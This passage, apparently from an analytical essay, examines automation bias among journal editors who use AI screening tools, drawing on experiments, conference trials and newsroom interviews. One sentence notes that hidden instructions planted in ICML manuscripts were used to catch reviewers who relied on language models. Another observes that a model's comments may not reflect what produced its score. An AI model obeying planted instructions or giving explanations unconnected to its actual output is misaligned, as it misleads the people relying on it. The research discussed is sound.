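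Workload is a plausible cause of over-reliance. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that productivity targets and lack of time turn careful scrutiny into routine acceptance, so the cause lies in the workplace as much as in the user's mind. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, likewise look for causes in the technical design and the organisation as well as in the user. A hurried editor may well check less, but more time would probably not solve the whole problem. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even when people had only one task to do. Time pressure also did not make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, though it made their errors larger when they did follow it.

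A tool may also make people feel less responsible. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that AI input diffuses users' perceived responsibility for racial bias in decisions. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of commission (correlation 0.66). But they answered the question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

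MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI weakens the sense of responsibility that makes people think ahead about the consequences of their actions. One of the studies behind the article only partially supports this. The more people trusted a self-driving car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the situation to take back control. But their sense of agency, or feeling of control over what happens, had no significant influence on whether they intended to do so. They also said they accepted responsibility for the car. An editor could likewise sincerely accept responsibility for every rejection without opening the papers.

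### When people distrust the tool

People also sometimes rely too little on automated advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount or avoid an algorithm's advice after seeing it make errors, even when the algorithm does better than human judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence and warn against concluding that people always rely on automation too much.

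At the invented journal, an editor might discover that the tool had flagged an excellent paper and decide never to look at its scores again. If she then sent every paper out for review, she would save the other 29 sound papers but waste 630 reviews. If she went back to screening by hand instead, whether authors benefited would depend on how many sound papers she rejected. The invented case doesn't include that number, and a real journal would have to measure it.

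A remedy for over-reliance therefore has to get editors to check the tool's flags, because that is the only way to find the wrong ones and override them. Making editors more suspicious is not enough. An editor who overrides flags at random will send out 21 bad papers for every sound one she saves.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the editor checks a share s of the flags, chosen at random, and that a check on a wrongly flagged paper finds the error with probability d. If she follows every flag that she does not check, the number of sound papers she rejects is

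30 × (1 − s × d).

The table gives the result for a careful check that finds 80 percent of errors and a cursory one that finds 40 percent.

| Share of flags checked | Sound papers rejected, d = 0.8 | Sound papers rejected, d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| One in five | about 25 | about 28 |
| Half | 18 | 24 |
| All | 6 | 18 |

Checking one flag in five saves only about five papers, though it might look like respectable oversight. Checking every flag badly saves no more papers than checking half of them well. Weak automation bias lowers s because the editor doesn't open the paper, while strong automation bias lowers d because she opens it but still follows the score.

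Checking a flag also seldom seems worthwhile. Only one flag in 22 is wrong, and a careful check finds four out of five errors, so the editor has to make 27.5 checks on average to save one paper. If each check takes 20 minutes, that is more than nine hours of reading. If we ignore the risk that she overrides a correct flag, a check is worth making when losing a sound paper is more than 27.5 times as bad as spending 20 minutes on a check.

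That is plausible if the author's lost months are counted in full. But the editor spends the nine hours, and the author gets most of the benefit. An editor who considered only her own time would hardly check the tool's advice, even if she judged its reliability accurately.

The editor's experience would encourage her to check less. Suppose she carefully checks her first 20 flags. She has about a 48 percent chance of finding no errors, and could reasonably start to think that checking is a waste of time. If she then stops, she will not discover otherwise, because desk-rejected papers get no reviews.

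She can do better by choosing which flags to check. Suppose the fifth of flagged papers that score closest to the threshold contains half of the wrong flags. If she checks only that fifth, she saves 12 papers instead of about five for the same work. This works only if the tool is less reliable near the threshold, which the journal could test by also sending some papers with very low scores to reviewers.

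### Making people accountable in advance

Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots check automation more by telling them beforehand that they would have to justify their decisions, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, Mosier and colleagues found this in an analysis after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable.

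Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got better results with students in 2000. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as following the moving target, did not have this effect. Perhaps the pilots already felt answerable for safety, so being held accountable by an experimenter added little.

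A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were accountable. The result fits the idea that accountable people compensate for a bad aid, though a military search task is very different from judging a manuscript.

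Journals should hold editors accountable for accuracy. A publisher that judges its editors mainly by how quickly they decide discourages them from checking the tool's advice, because checking takes time. It could instead tell them that it will pick some desk rejections at random and ask them to explain what was wrong with each paper. An editor who expected that would have a reason to work out what, if anything, was wrong with a paper before rejecting it.

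The effect of accountability also depends on who asks for the explanation. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often makes people work harder and decide better, but can make decisions worse when people try to anticipate what someone else would prefer. If an editor knows that her publisher dislikes decisions that differ from the tool's, accountability to the publisher will make her adopt more of the tool's flags.

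Jovchevski and colleagues give a real example of this pressure. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not think tools that predict reoffending were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since the respondents did not overtrust the tools. But the person affected by the decision is no better off, and training the respondents to be more sceptical would not help, because they already are.

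### Deciding before seeing the advice

An editor could also write down her own view of a paper before the tool shows its score. Her view would then be independent of the tool, and she would notice when it differed from the score. With Alchemist Review, the editor sees the tool's output first.

The two experiments on strong automation bias suggest that deciding before seeing the advice is not enough to prevent over-reliance. The pathologists had made their own assessments first, and some still gave up correct ones. Participants in the cooperation game had also judged the stranger before they saw the advice. Neither experiment was designed to compare people who decided first with people who saw the advice first, so they don't show how much the order helps.

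Deciding first leaves a record. Rosbach and colleagues could count the 38 harmful changes only because they knew what each pathologist had thought without the AI. A journal that kept the editor's first opinion could see how often the tool changed her mind, and later check whether the changes were improvements. But she has to read the paper first, and publishers buy these tools largely to save that time. A journal might therefore ask for a first opinion on only a sample of papers. This would show how the tool affects its editors, but would protect only the authors whose papers were sampled.

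### Explanations and confidence displays

Explaining a recommendation more fully does not always change how much people rely on it, though it seems an obvious way to help them spot mistakes. The National Intelligence University (2023) describes a study in which participants said they relied more on an AI system's advice when it came with more explanation, but they did not. The university suggests that letting people choose how much explanation they get may be more useful than giving everyone more.

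Explaining why an automated system makes mistakes can increase undeserved trust in it. Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Participants trusted the aid more when the researchers also explained why it might make mistakes. A publisher that puts a paragraph about the tool's limitations next to every score might get the same effect, because a tool can seem safer when people understand its faults.

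Tech Policy Press argues that explanations help only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when users have some incentive to scrutinise the result. Under those conditions, a comment such as "the sample size on page 6 is too small for the stated test" could be valuable because the editor can check it on page 6. To check a comment that the paper lacks significance, she would have to read the paper and know the field.

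Showing the system's confidence in each case is more promising. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias tends to increase when people lack this information, and also when an aid tells them what to do instead of helping them analyse the situation. A tool could therefore replace the word "reject" with the probability that each paper merits review. The editor would treat a paper at 2 percent differently from one at 40 percent. If both papers carried the same flag, she could not tell from it which was more likely to merit review, even if she knew that 95 percent of flags were right. The probabilities would have to be accurate for her own journal.

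Skitka's scenarios suggest that reliance also depends on what appears beside the recommendation. People weighed the computer and the gauges sensibly when both were equally easy to see. On a screening page, the score is prominent but the paper is behind a link. A fairer design might open the paper by default, or show its main result at the same size as the score.

### Reminders, a second person and training

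Skitka tested some simpler remedies in an experiment with 144 students, who flew the simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Some learned in training that they must check every instruction, and others learned only that they could. Neither the prompt, the training nor a second crew member significantly reduced either kind of error, although both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments. A reminder on the screen or a second editor who looks at the same score would therefore probably not help a journal much.

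Training about automation bias itself did work. It covered what errors of commission and omission are and how to avoid them, and students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had the ordinary training. It may have worked because, unlike the instruction to check everything, it gave students a reason to check.

Jovchevski and colleagues would go further and build friction into the tools, so that people have to reflect before accepting a recommendation. This demands more of users than the word "Verify", which Skitka's students could ignore. But friction also takes time, and an editor with hundreds of flags to get through may learn to click past it.

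Even the training that worked reduced this error by only about a third. The students who received it still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. If the training reduced the invented editor's wrongful rejections by the same proportion, she would still reject 20 of the 30 sound papers.

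## What has been observed in journals and newsrooms

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often journal editors overrule a screening tool, or how often they follow one that is wrong. A study of this would need the tool's recommendation for each paper, the editor's decision, and a later judgment by reviewers who had seen neither. Hum's test of Alchemist Review lacked that independent judgment. The claim that editors over-rely on these tools is therefore an inference from experiments on other groups, such as pilots, students and pathologists. Some reviewers and editors also use AI tools without disclosing it, which *Fighting Fire with Fire* calls "shadow AI" and describes as difficult for journals to observe or measure.

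The best field evidence comes from computer science conferences, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. Area chairs do much of what journal editors do, overseeing a paper's reviewers and recommending a decision. Several conferences have tried AI advice on a large scale, but according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), they still limit AI's formal authority over decisions. Their results therefore concern advice weaker than a recommendation to reject a paper.

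### AI feedback on human reviews

At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviewers received AI feedback on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five language models that looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It sent suggestions to the reviewer, who could ignore them. The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive this feedback.

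Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. They adopted only about 18 percent of the individual suggestions. Average scores did not change significantly. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 percent of papers with none. Given the number of papers, this difference could be due to chance, and the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to an increase of about three percentage points.

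This was a weak test of over-reliance, because the system commented on how reviewers expressed their criticisms and not on whether a paper was good. A reviewer could accept every suggestion without changing her verdict, and area chairs never saw the feedback.

The feedback does not seem to have made reviewers feel less responsible. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. Asked on a seven-point scale whether using the AI made them feel less accountable, respondents averaged 3.63, slightly on the disagree side of neutral. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The respondents were probably more interested in the tool than most reviewers, since 57 percent said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial.

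### AI reviews beside human ones

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further and gave decision-makers an AI review to read. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received a clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation. Area chairs and senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers went on to a second round.

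In a survey, 13.8 percent of responses from reviewers and chairs said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6 percent said it had not. These answers may understate the AI's influence, because people do not always notice what has influenced them. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group to compare decisions with. The survey also shows very little about the people who made the decisions, since only 12 of the 1,434 responses about AI reviews from reviewers and chairs came from area chairs.

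Biswas and colleagues planted flaws in published papers and found that the AI review system caught 76 percent of the errors of correctness, but only 45 percent of the flaws concerning significance. The most common complaint in the survey's written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance badly, which fits the results for finance papers. An editor would therefore have better grounds for relying on an AI review's report of a faulty proof than on its judgment that a paper is unimportant.

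At least one journal has also used AI reviews to speed up its decisions. According to the peer-review newsletter Scalene, the medical journal *NEJM AI* published an editorial in November 2025 about a process that combines human and AI review and takes at most seven days for selected papers. If the selected papers differ from the rest, comparing the two groups' outcomes would not show what the AI contributed.

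### Allowing AI or banning it

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested two rules for reviewers. One banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, took the papers whose authors would accept either rule and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the ban, leaving 15,191 under the permissive rule.

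The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of those under the permissive rule. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7 percent longer. Some papers in the permissive group had reviewers who were under the ban, which could have hidden an effect. The researchers therefore also randomly assigned individual reviewers to a rule and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). Allowing AI under these conditions did not appear to make reviewers noticeably harsher or more lenient on average.

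Reviewers did not always follow the rules that the experiment compared, but the rules still produced a large difference in use. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, compared with 91.5 percent under the permissive rule. Only 14.8 percent of reviewers under the permissive rule said they had asked a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which that rule prohibited. The experiment therefore provides much more evidence about using AI to help with reading and writing than about using it to judge papers.

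An unchanged acceptance rate can also hide mistakes about individual papers. If AI advice led a conference to reject 30 sound papers and accept 30 weak ones in their place, the rate would stay the same. The author in the invented case is complaining about this kind of mistake. Kim and colleagues measured how many papers the conference accepted, not whether it accepted the right ones.

Observational studies are less reassuring. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis in which at least 15.8 percent of ICLR reviews were AI-assisted, and names inflated ratings as a risk. Fichtl and colleagues cite a finding by Russo Latona and colleagues that AI reviews tend to overrate borderline papers. Reviewers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, a problem that random assignment avoids. But the ICML rules forbade reviewers to hand over the whole review to AI, and doing so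 may be what inflates scores. If so, both sets of findings could be correct.

### What area chairs report

ICML gave its area chairs no specific guidance on language models. About 9 percent of them, 160 people, answered the survey, and 75 of those had used a model. Kim and colleagues analysed 72 descriptions of this use. Nearly half of these chairs had used a model to polish their writing, and nearly half to combine the reviewers' opinions into a summary. Only 8 percent had asked a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

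Even when a chair asks only for a summary of the reviews, the model influences which objections she notices. If the summary leaves out a fatal error that only one reviewer found, she may recommend acceptance without having disagreed with any advice. This error of omission would not appear in a count of how often chairs overrule AI recommendations.

About half of the chairs who used a model said it made them more confident in their evaluations, and nearly three quarters said it saved them time. These answers do not show whether the chairs relied on it too much, because good advice and misplaced trust can both make people faster and more confident. Of the reviewers who used a model, 83.7 percent said they read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, but nobody observed them doing so, and the survey excluded people whom the conference had caught breaking the rules. One respondent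 admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

There is some indirect evidence that chairs do not simply follow AI scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares scores with decisions for 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026 that had at least one human review and one AI review. Given one accepted and one rejected paper chosen at random, the human scores ranked the accepted paper higher about 82 percent of the time, and the AI scores about 71 percent. Chairs may have recognised the AI reviews and given them less weight, or they may have ignored the source of each review and the human reviewers noticed more of what the chairs cared about. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations.

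An experiment designed for the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference would give better evidence about reviewers. According to NeurIPS, it randomly assigns reviewers, paper by paper, to work without AI, with an AI assistant they can use freely, or with one that offers more structured guidance. The system logs the full exchange between reviewer and assistant, so researchers can compare the advice with the final review instead of relying on the reviewer's memory. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help each reviewer had. A journal could keep similar logs of how its editors use a screening tool.

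### More reports, less information

An editor can also act on an AI recommendation without knowing it, if a reviewer submits an AI-written report as his own. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore what might happen as this becomes easier. The model's results depend on its assumptions and are not evidence that journals have reached this point.

Each potential reviewer can decline an invitation, read the paper and write a real report, or accept and submit an AI report without evaluating the paper. Accepting costs him k in time and obligations. Reading costs a further c, which is lower for more conscientious people. He gets a reward w for appearing to have done the job properly, and an AI report earns a fraction g of that reward, depending on how convincing it looks. His payoffs are

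- 0 if he declines,
- w − k − c if he reads the paper,
- gw − k if he submits an AI report.

Submitting an AI report is better than declining when g is greater than k/w. Suppose k is 2 and w is 5, so the threshold is 0.4. When g is below 0.4, only people with a reading effort of 3 or less accept, and they all read the paper. If three in ten potential reviewers are in this group, ten invitations bring in three real reports. When g is just above 0.4, the other seven also accept but submit AI reports, so the editor gets ten reports, of which three are real.

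The editor still has the three real reports, but in the model she cannot tell which they are, so she averages all ten. Hakobyan assumes that an AI report is pure noise. With these numbers, the average of all ten reports has more than three times as much noise variance, relative to the information about the paper, as the average of the three real ones. If AI reports become still more convincing, some conscientious reviewers also stop reading. At g = 0.8, an AI report gives a payoff of 2, so only reviewers with a reading cost of 1 or less still read the paper.

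Hakobyan's advice to editors comes from adding authors to the model. Authors compete for a limited number of places by polishing their manuscripts, which takes effort but does not increase the number of papers accepted. Polish only impresses reviewers who read the manuscripts, so when fewer of them do, authors polish less and are better off, while the editor is worse off. If the editor starts screening out AI reports, polishing becomes worthwhile again. To monitor reviewers without making authors worse off, she has to accept a larger share of papers. Hakobyan therefore recommends stricter acceptance standards before the threshold and looser ones, combined with detection, after it.

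The model's assumption that AI reports contain no information is too strong, since GPT-5's scores correlated with human scores and the AAAI system found many real errors. The model also leaves out reviewers who read the paper and use AI as well, which many ICML reviewers said they did. And its reviewers do not consider the risk of detection when they decide what to do. Real reviewers may well consider it after ICML, where hidden instructions in the manuscripts exposed 398 reviewers who had broken the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

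The number of reviewer reports on a paper is poor evidence of how carefully anyone has examined it, especially if AI makes people more willing to accept invitations to review. An editor who cites three negative reports to defend a rejection may be relying on one person's judgment and two outputs from similar AI models.

### What authors want

Authors have opinions about how far editors should rely on AI. In *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing*, Alves, Kučinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a survey that the journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics* sent to 28,787 recent authors and co-authors in May 2025. The survey received 2,944 responses, about 10 percent, from 69 countries. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers made up 42 percent of respondents, and mid-career and senior scientists made up 55 percent.

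Most respondents supported AI for routine work such as checking manuscripts for completeness or plagiarism. Many also welcomed AI suggestions for reviewers, provided that editors kept oversight. They clearly opposed the use of AI in every part of manuscript evaluation, and they wanted the journal to tell authors when it used AI in editorial work or peer review. Junior researchers were somewhat more receptive than senior ones. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, so the results may not represent all astronomers.

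The ICML survey instead asked whether the conference should try out clearly labelled AI reviews as an additional input. Of 1,457 respondents, 53.9 percent supported some form of trial and 29.9 percent opposed any use of fully automated reviews. The result is compatible with the astronomers' answers, since an extra review leaves the decision to a person. Neither survey shows how editors behave. But if authors accept AI assistance because they expect an editor to exercise judgment, a journal that promises human oversight misleads them when the editor reads little more than the score.

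### Who holds authority in a newsroom

Research on newsrooms describes how editors might lose control of decisions they formally still make. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviews 209 records, mostly academic work on journalism, how people use computers, and the fairness and accountability of AI. It divides editorial authority into three parts. Decision rights are the power to choose what to publish and how to present it. Epistemic warrant is having one's claims recognised as legitimate knowledge. Responsibility concerns who can be held accountable for the result.

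The division is useful because a tool can take over one part without the others. The editor in the invented case kept the right to decide, and large publishers would say she kept the responsibility. But her reasons for thinking the paper was weak came mainly from the software.

Sorrentino and colleagues describe two shifts in authority. The first, inside the newsroom, is from journalists to language models. It can happen without a manager ordering it, as journalists gradually defer to a model because it is part of their normal workflow and its output matches the outlet's voice and seems to reflect its standards. Automation bias adds to the effect. The second shift is from newsrooms to the technology companies that supply AI systems and distribute news. An outlet that depends on a supplier's model has little say in how that model works. Involving journalists in designing tools could help them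 keep some authority, but Sorrentino and colleagues warn that it can be a token exercise.

The review explains how authority could shift away from editors, but cannot show how often it does. Sorrentino and colleagues included only studies that dealt with some aspect of this shift, so their sample may leave out newsrooms where editors use AI and remain firmly in charge. They also acknowledge that other researchers might have organised the same material differently.

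### Human oversight under strain

Interviews with people in the industry support parts of this account. Ramaa Sharma spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026). Almost every newsroom still treated human oversight as its main safeguard for AI-generated content, but several interviewees doubted how well it was working. Annika Ruoranen, formerly in charge of responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, said the middle managers expected to take on AI governance were already overloaded. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who has a similar role at Czech Television, pointed out that it is easy not to open the sources an AI system cites.

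Staff at Scroll, an Indian news site, had to check AI-assisted work far more closely than they otherwise would have, and it tired them. Scroll responded by limiting how much of this work it expects them to review. The interviewees were mostly talking about AI-generated text, so it is an inference that checking screening recommendations would tire journal editors in the same way. A journal would also find Scroll's solution harder to copy, because it cannot easily reduce the number of papers it receives, whereas a newsroom can produce less AI-assisted text. If the invented journal limited how many of the 660 flags its editor had to check, it would need another editor for the rest or have to send some flagged papers to reviewers without a check.

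The interviews also show that a newsroom can keep some control over a vendor. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated with its vendor for regular automated tests of its chatbot and runs its own evaluations every two weeks. Other outlets may lack the staff or bargaining power to do this. They may also have little incentive, since efficiency was the most common measure of success for AI in a survey of 448 newsrooms cited in the article.

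Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, distinguishes between having a person check individual outputs and having one look for patterns across many. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the example of translation software that favours male pronouns. Nobody could detect this bias from one text, but it would show up in 10,000. Likewise, an editor who carefully checked one low score might never discover that her tool marks down authors who write in a second language. The publisher is much better placed to find out because it can see the scores for all its journals.

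## When an adopted recommendation is the editor's own decision

A rejection at the invented journal takes effect only when the editor issues it. Most philosophers who write about decision-support tools think issuing it is not enough to make the decision her own. They disagree about what else she needs, particularly whether she has to understand the tool or only the paper.

### Values she never endorsed

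Zeiser holds that a decision belongs to a person when it reflects her own value judgments. He also holds that a tool that recommends an action already contains value judgments about what the decision should achieve, which means are acceptable and how to weigh the costs. If someone follows the recommendation, those judgments shape the outcome. But they are hers only if she has endorsed them, and she cannot endorse judgments she does not know about. If she does not know about them, the decision is less hers than it would have been if she had understood and endorsed them. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap.

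His example is a recruiter called Susan, who has one job to offer and many applicants. When she reads the applications herself, she wants gender balance and diversity but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. These judgments make the choice Susan's. Because she is short of time, she uses a tool to rank the applicants and recommend some of them. She understands the tool well in general, but does not know exactly how it weighs work experience against education or how it treats a declared commitment to diversity. If she simply follows its recommendation, she still makes the final decision, but less of her judgment goes into it.

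A decision can fail to be the editor's own even when the tool is right. If the editor in the invented case adopts all 660 rejection flags without knowing what they are based on, the 630 correct rejections are no more her own decisions than the 30 mistaken ones.

Zeiser thinks that even if the tool happens to value exactly what Susan values, its decision expresses her agency only if she has some insight into the tool's values. He supports this with an intuition from Zheng's work on implicit bias. There seems to be a moral difference between a person who would endorse the influence of her bias if she knew about it and a person who would not, and biased behaviour clearly belongs to the one who would. But that person does not know about her bias either. By the same standard, an editor who would endorse the tool's values if she saw them would own its decisions without that insight, even if their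 values matched only by chance.

A better argument for Zeiser's view is that an editor who adopts every flag would keep doing so if the vendor switched to a model that gives more weight to polished prose. Her values therefore don't control the rejections, even while the tool's flags match them.

### Recommendations and information

Zeiser distinguishes prescriptive tools, which recommend a course of action, from descriptive tools, which supply information and leave the choice open. Software that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous is descriptive. A doctor who accepts this classification could still remove the mole, watch it or leave it alone, depending on the patient. In a newsroom, a tool that predicts a story will draw many readers is descriptive, while one that advises putting the story at the top of the page is prescriptive.

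A tool that predicts what other experts would do can also be used prescriptively. Zeiser describes a network trained on doctors' past decisions about breast cancer that gives each possible treatment a probability. Doctors can read the probabilities as recommendations, but they can't tell from the numbers what made a treatment good. An editor has the same difficulty with a score from software trained on her predecessors' decisions.

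An AI tool's score of 3 out of 10 is information if the editor weighs it alongside what she has read, but it becomes a recommendation if she takes it as a reason to stop reading.

Even descriptive tools are not neutral, because their designers' choices reflect values. Zeiser cites a study by Buolamwini and Gebru of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. The software made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women, largely because of unrepresentative training data. Correcting the data would require someone to decide which differences between people they should cover, even though the original problem may have been due to carelessness.

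He adds that a person's character also includes how she handles evidence, including how sure she wants to be before she acts and how careful she is not to disadvantage anyone. An editor who relies on software to detect paper mills has accepted someone else's view of how much evidence is enough.

### Seeing the values, setting them or leaving them out

One of Zeiser's remedies is to show people the tool's values so that they can endorse or reject them. Techniques for explaining opaque software help a little. They might show which change to a manuscript would have raised its score, but the editor would still have to work out whether that change should matter. Zeiser therefore prefers, where possible, tools that people can understand from the outset. For a journal, that might be a list of criteria with visible weights.

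An editor can also endorse a tool's values too easily. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that working with a decision-support tool can shift a person's values without her noticing. An editor who learned the job from a tool's scores might sincerely endorse the values behind them because she never had the chance to form others.

Seeing the values also does little to help an editor who disagrees with them, so another remedy is to let her set them. Zeiser favours tools that let users state or select their preferences, rather than tools that infer them from users' data. Silverchair's console partly allows this by letting editors rewrite prompts, although GPT-4o's scores for finance papers showed that a written instruction may not have the intended effect.

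Customising the tool raises the question of whose values should count, because an editor judges on behalf of a journal, as Susan does on behalf of her company. If every editor adjusted the tool to her own taste, each rejection might be attributable to somebody, but whether a paper was accepted would depend even more on which editor handled it. An editor can reasonably treat a decision as her own if it follows criteria she accepts as right for her journal, even if she would personally prefer others.

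The last remedy is to use software only for information and leave value judgments to people. The AI reviews at the AAAI conference came close to this, since they gave no score or recommendation. Because descriptive tools also reflect values, Zeiser concludes that ownership of a decision is a matter of degree. How much ownership matters depends on the task. It matters little for a check for missing files, which doesn't need to express anything about the editor.

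### Knowing what she is doing

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss blame rather than ownership. They start from the premise that people can be blamed only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, and point out that a person may know this under one description of the action but not another. If a woman flips a switch and, through an unforeseeable chain of events, electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution.

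Their main example is Herbert, a human resources manager who rejects a Black woman called April because a hiring tool advised it. The tool is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. He knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for discrimination. An explanation of the advice would change this, because even indirect clues, such as the weight the tool gave to April's zip code, hobbies and college, should make him suspicious enough to compare her with similar candidates.

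The editor knows she is rejecting a paper with a low score, but she may not know that the paper is sound or that it scored low because its author writes in a second language. Her excuse is weaker than Herbert's, because Baum and colleagues stipulate that his ignorance is not his fault, whereas she could have opened the paper unless her workload prevented it. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina argues that using AI is not like having a gun to one's head. The user can still look for the relevant information, and may be to blame for her ignorance if she does not.

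The editor's ignorance of the tool's bias is easier to excuse, because she could read this paper very carefully and still not discover that the tool marks down authors like this one.

### When the editor and the tool disagree

Baum and colleagues think that people most need a tool's reasons when they disagree with it. In a second version of their story, Herbert goes through the leading applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the tool leaves her out. His reasons are good but not conclusive. The tool may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so he does not know whether he would wrong April by rejecting her or harm his company by keeping her in his top three. Baum and colleagues argue that either choice would therefore be arbitrary.

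Some disagreements are about facts, where the person and the tool have different information or differ over how certain it is. Suppose the comment on the rejected paper is that the study had no control group, but an appendix describes one. The editor can settle this disagreement by checking the appendix.

In a disagreement of relation, the editor and the tool have the same facts but differ on how those facts count as reasons. Suppose both rate a paper 8 out of 10 for originality and 4 for prose, and acceptance requires a weighted average of 6. The paper scores 6.8 if originality gets 70 percent of the weight, as the editor prefers, but 5.2 if it gets 30 percent, as in the tool's formula. Rereading the paper will not help, because the disagreement is over what the journal should value. Likewise, the editors who cut back on Trump stories could agree that the stories drew big audiences and still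 think this should count for less. Zeiser considers such disagreements an especially serious threat to ownership, since a tool can get every fact right and still promote values its user rejects.

One fact can also weaken the reason that another provides. The plagiarism report on Megan Fritts's paper may have been right about the 42 percent match, but the matching text was her own unpublished dissertation, which removed most of the reason to suspect plagiarism. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to identify the role each fact played. If an editor learns only that a paper would have passed with better English, she cannot tell whether the tool counted the prose as a fault or misinterpreted the argument because of it. She might agree that poor prose is a fault, but she would not want to reject a paper because software misinterpreted it.

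They conclude that advice without reasons is pointless when the user agrees with it or already has conclusive reasons of her own, and that it otherwise undermines her responsibility. This assumes that she has made up her own mind first. A tool that spares her the work of doing so can save her hours, even if her decisions stay the same.

Baum and colleagues also concede that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement, although records may be equally good or hard to establish. Suppose the editor at the invented journal reads every flagged paper, recognises 80 percent of the 30 sound ones and mistakenly approves 10 percent of the 630 unfit ones. She will disagree with the tool about 24 sound papers and 63 unfit ones, so she will be right in 24 of 87 disagreements, or about 28 percent. If she mistakenly approved only 2 percent of the unfit papers, she would be right in about 66 percent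 of disagreements.

Even at 28 percent, she can decide rationally without knowing the tool's reasons, as long as the journal has measured both her error rate and the tool's. She should send the paper out if the journal's threshold for review is 10 percent and reject it if the threshold is 50 percent.

But if she rejects the paper because she is usually wrong about flagged papers she likes, the author still learns nothing about his paper. Her reason justifies deferring to the tool, but it doesn't identify any fault in his work.

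### Explanations that may not be true

The comment beside a score may have little to do with what lowered the score. Baum and colleagues want explanations to cite the information the software relied on, not a story made up afterwards. They admit that this is difficult, because a neural network may have nothing resembling a reasoning process, or may have one too complicated for people to understand. They suggest building a simpler model that gives roughly the same advice in similar cases and explaining that model instead. They point out that people's explanations of their own actions are often approximations too.

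An approximate explanation of an AI tool's output can be useful, since it might reveal that an image classifier labelled an animal a wolf because there was snow in the picture. But a language model can write a plausible comment on a manuscript whether or not the comment reflects what produced the score, so how well the comment reads is no evidence that it explains the score, even approximately.

How much this matters depends on why the editor wants the explanation. If the tool's comment identifies a fatal error and she confirms that the error is real, she can reject the paper for it, even if the error is not what led the tool to its recommendation.

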